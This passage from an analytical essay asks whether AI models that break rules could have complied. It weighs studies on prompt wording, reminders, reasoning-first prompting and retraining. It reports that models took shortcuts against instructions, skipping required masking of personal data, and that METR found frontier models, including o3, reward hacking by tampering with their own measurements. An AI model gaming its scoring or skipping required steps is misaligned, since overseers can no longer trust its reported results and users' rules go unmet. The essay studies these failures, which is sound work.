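### Stating the stakes

Shin also varied the request's description of the task. The table gives the compliance rate, in per cent, for the three non-default wordings.

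| Model | Bans reading in batches | Mentions a senior auditor | Mentions a deadline tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 31 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 60 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 |

Every model except Llama reached at least 62% with one of the wordings, so the default rate of 0% was a very poor guide to what they could do. The kind of reason that worked is also evidence of how much control the models had. If only the gallows would stop a man, he may have very little self-control, but if a passing remark would stop him, he probably has plenty, and mentioning a deadline is closer to a passing remark.

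GPT-4o shows why a single test is not enough. It complied 0% of the time when the ban was only repeated, but 62% of the time when the request mentioned a senior auditor. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the model was unable to comply. Oddly, the deadline made three models comply fully, even though a deadline is a reason to take the shortcut and approaching deadlines were among the triggers for disclosing personal information in *Trilemma*. Perhaps any sign that the task matters makes a model follow the instructions more closely, even if that sign is also a reason to hurry.

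Part of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions rather than higher stakes. Shin summarises the default wording as "check these files", and that wording may have stated the rule less firmly than the others did. If so, the models were more like an employee who misunderstood what was required than one who ignored it.

Shin thinks the models take shortcuts because their training rewarded what they wrote and not how they worked, which would make the failure motivational. Shin supports this by comparing tasks. Average compliance was 97% when the instruction was to record a reason for every decision, but 4% when it was to find and mask personal information before analysing a file, even though the masking task offered no batch tool. Written reasons please the people who rate a model's answers, but those people can't see the order in which the model worked. The pattern fits Shin's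 explanation, but the tasks also differ in difficulty. Recording reasons takes one kind of step, while masking requires several in the right order, so a lack of skill could explain some of the difference.

Shin goes further and claims that such training makes a gap between what models promise and what they do structurally inevitable. That claim is too strong if it means the models cannot avoid the gap, since several avoided it completely when the wording changed.

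### Reminders

A reminder can show whether a model failed because it did not use something it knew. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026) gives the clearest example. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about what a character knew but only 27.5% of those that required it to predict or judge her behaviour.

In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, and the crisps inside are mouldy. The model answers that Mary is unlikely to know about the mould. It then chooses between two predictions of what she will do, one that assumes she doesn't know and one that assumes she does. The reminder repeated the model's earlier answer about what Mary knew just before the new question, so it added no new facts. The table shows how often Llama predicted the behaviour correctly with this and other kinds of help.

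| Help given | Behaviour predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Brief training on a similar question and its answer | 37.1% |
| Reminder of the model's own answer | 63.2% |
| A similar question and its answer in the prompt | 66.0% |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7% |

The reminder raised Llama's score by 34 percentage points from 28.9%, which is strong evidence that Llama had the relevant fact available and was not using it. But every question had two options, so guessing would score 50%, and Llama scored much lower than that without the reminder. Something was biasing it towards the wrong answer, probably the facts that the story states but Mary does not know. If the reminder had only removed that bias and left Llama to guess, its score would have risen to about 50%. Only the remaining 13 points of the gain require Llama to have applied the fact correctly.

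A failed reminder can also be informative. One benchmark in the same study tracked how characters' beliefs and emotions changed over five scenes. The researchers gave the models a table of the correct mental states in each scene and then asked how they had changed. Qwen-2.5-7B got only 42.2% right, Llama 22.0% and GPT-oss-20B 14.5%. The last score is about what guessing would give on questions with seven or eight options. Since the models had the facts, they probably lacked the skill of combining them, though a different table layout might have helped.

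For the shop's assistant, the equivalent would be a note, just before it sends the email, that the draft contains a home address and the shop forbids sending one. If the assistant then left the address out, it could refrain, and its earlier failure may have been a lapse of recognition. But the note might also have worked as a warning that someone cared about the rule, which would suggest that the earlier failure was one of motivation. To separate these explanations, the developer could test one note that mentions the address but not the rule, and another that stresses the rule without mentioning the address. If the assistant sent the address after every version, a strong pull would become a more likely explanation.

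### Reasoning first

People sometimes hastily break promises they would have kept after a moment's thought. If a model complied only when it reasoned first, that would show it could comply when given room to reason, but not that it could comply otherwise. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning first improved compliance somewhat. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) report the opposite result in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*.

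They assembled 4,941 requests for advice on personal, social and ethical dilemmas. For each one, a model rated ten broad values, including security, achievement and tradition, according to whether its advice should encourage them, discourage them or stay neutral. In separate runs it gave the advice, either at once or after writing out four steps of reasoning. Another language model then judged which values the advice had encouraged or discouraged. The researchers scored the match between the stated and expressed values on a scale from 0 to 1, where random labels would score about 0.3. These are the results for 500 of the requests:

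| Model | Advice given at once | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4528 | 0.4150 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4770 | 0.4324 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4420 | 0.3988 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4772 | 0.4978 |

Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in one. Rakshit and colleagues call the failure "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that the model appears to reason from principles but does not act on them. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice.

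This does not show that the models could not act on their stated values. Useful advice about whether to leave a job cannot promote ten values at once, and omitting one is not a violation in the way that sending out an address is. Reasoning can also reveal a good reason to depart from an initial rating. A doctor who values a patient's independence may decide, after thinking about the case, that she should press him to accept treatment. Her advice would be scored as a failure, even though it responded to reasons better than her initial rating did.

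Rakshit and colleagues then tested whether correcting the reasoning or the finished advice helped. Other models compared the values in GPT-4o's text with the values it had stated, then drafted a revision. Two rounds of correcting the reasoning raised the score only from 0.432 to 0.444, while two rounds of correcting the advice raised it from 0.451 to 0.577. The second gain is partly a result of the test's design, because the system kept revisions that did well under the same method of judging values that was later used to score the results. But human raters also thought the corrected advice matched the stated values better in 65% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

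So the final text did not reliably reflect the better reasoning, which fits the volitional view. The successful corrections are weaker evidence about GPT-4o's own abilities, because the other models found the mismatch and planned the repair. They may have supplied an ability that GPT-4o lacked, much as an external program does when it carries out the steps of a puzzle.

### Retraining

If a model follows a rule after retraining, that does not show that it could have followed the rule before. Retraining changes the weights, and whether the model could have complied earlier depends on the old weights. Similarly, a patient's recovery in hospital does not show that he could have controlled himself on the night of the crime.

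If a model succeeds after very little training, it may already have had the ability, but it could also have learned a shortcut from the training. In the study of Mary and the crisps, the training consisted of only three small updates to a set of added weights, based on one answered question, and the researchers undid it before each new test. That one answer could still have taught the model to always choose what an ignorant person would do. Because the characters in these stories do not know the hidden fact, the model could then predict their behaviour correctly without considering what they know.

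For comparison, the researchers also trained the models on the text of the stories without any answers. This barely changed Llama's overall accuracy on the three kinds of question, which went from 51.5% to 51.7%, while training with answers raised it to 54.2%. On a harder benchmark about what one character thinks another believes, Llama scored 41.4% after training on the stories alone and 54.4% after training with answers. So the improvement depended on being shown answers, which makes it more likely that the models learned something new. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* therefore concludes that recovery does not establish that a model already had all the knowledge it needed.

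Examples in the prompt don't change a model's weights, but they can still teach it. Adding an answered question to the prompt raised Llama's score for predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 66.0%, but lowered its score for judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. If Llama had begun to use what it knew about Mary, both scores should have risen.

Shin ran a small retraining experiment of 24 sessions with two small models. Fine-tuning made the models choose the prescribed tool more often, but they did not complete the whole task more often. They may have lacked the skill to finish it, a problem that their preference for the wrong tool would have hidden. Retraining also improved the greedy agents' play, but it is similarly unclear whether they gained control or skill.

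A better experiment would be to train a model on one rule and test it on another. The developer could train the shop's assistant to withhold order numbers, using no examples that contained addresses, and then see whether it also began to withhold addresses. If it did, it must already have been able to recognise an address, because the training could not have taught it that. But the training might still have given it a new ability to act on what it recognised. If the assistant kept revealing addresses, that would prove even less, since the training may have been too narrow to carry over.

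### Agents that could have complied

Some violations leave less doubt that the model could have followed the rule. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In METR's tests, some of the most capable models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with how their work was measured when they were supposed to be improving a program. METR concluded that the models understood what users wanted, because they disavowed such methods when asked about them.

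The agents could have followed the rule even if the honest task was too hard for them. An agent that cannot make a program run faster can still hand in a slow program and leave the measurements alone. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, the instruction was to produce a correct list of moves, so a model that lost track of the discs could not comply.

Reward hacking also looks different from thrashing. When Opus 4.6 thrashed, it wrote 48 while calling it an accident, and the number served no purpose in its reasoning. An agent that manipulates its score has to find a weakness and adapt its actions to what it discovers, so a slip or a missing skill is an unlikely explanation. This does not prove that the agent could control its actions, since the Model Penal Code can excuse even a planned act.

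The most likely cause is that training rewarded high scores and left the agents with a stronger tendency to pursue them than to do what users intended. If an agent kept cheating after clear instructions, reminders and warnings, a defender of the volitional view could argue that the tendency had become irresistible. The same evidence would also fit an agent with a very strong preference that the warnings did not outweigh. Gee answered a similar argument about addiction by quoting an earlier case, which said that the law does not excuse a person "simply because he wanted to very, very badly".
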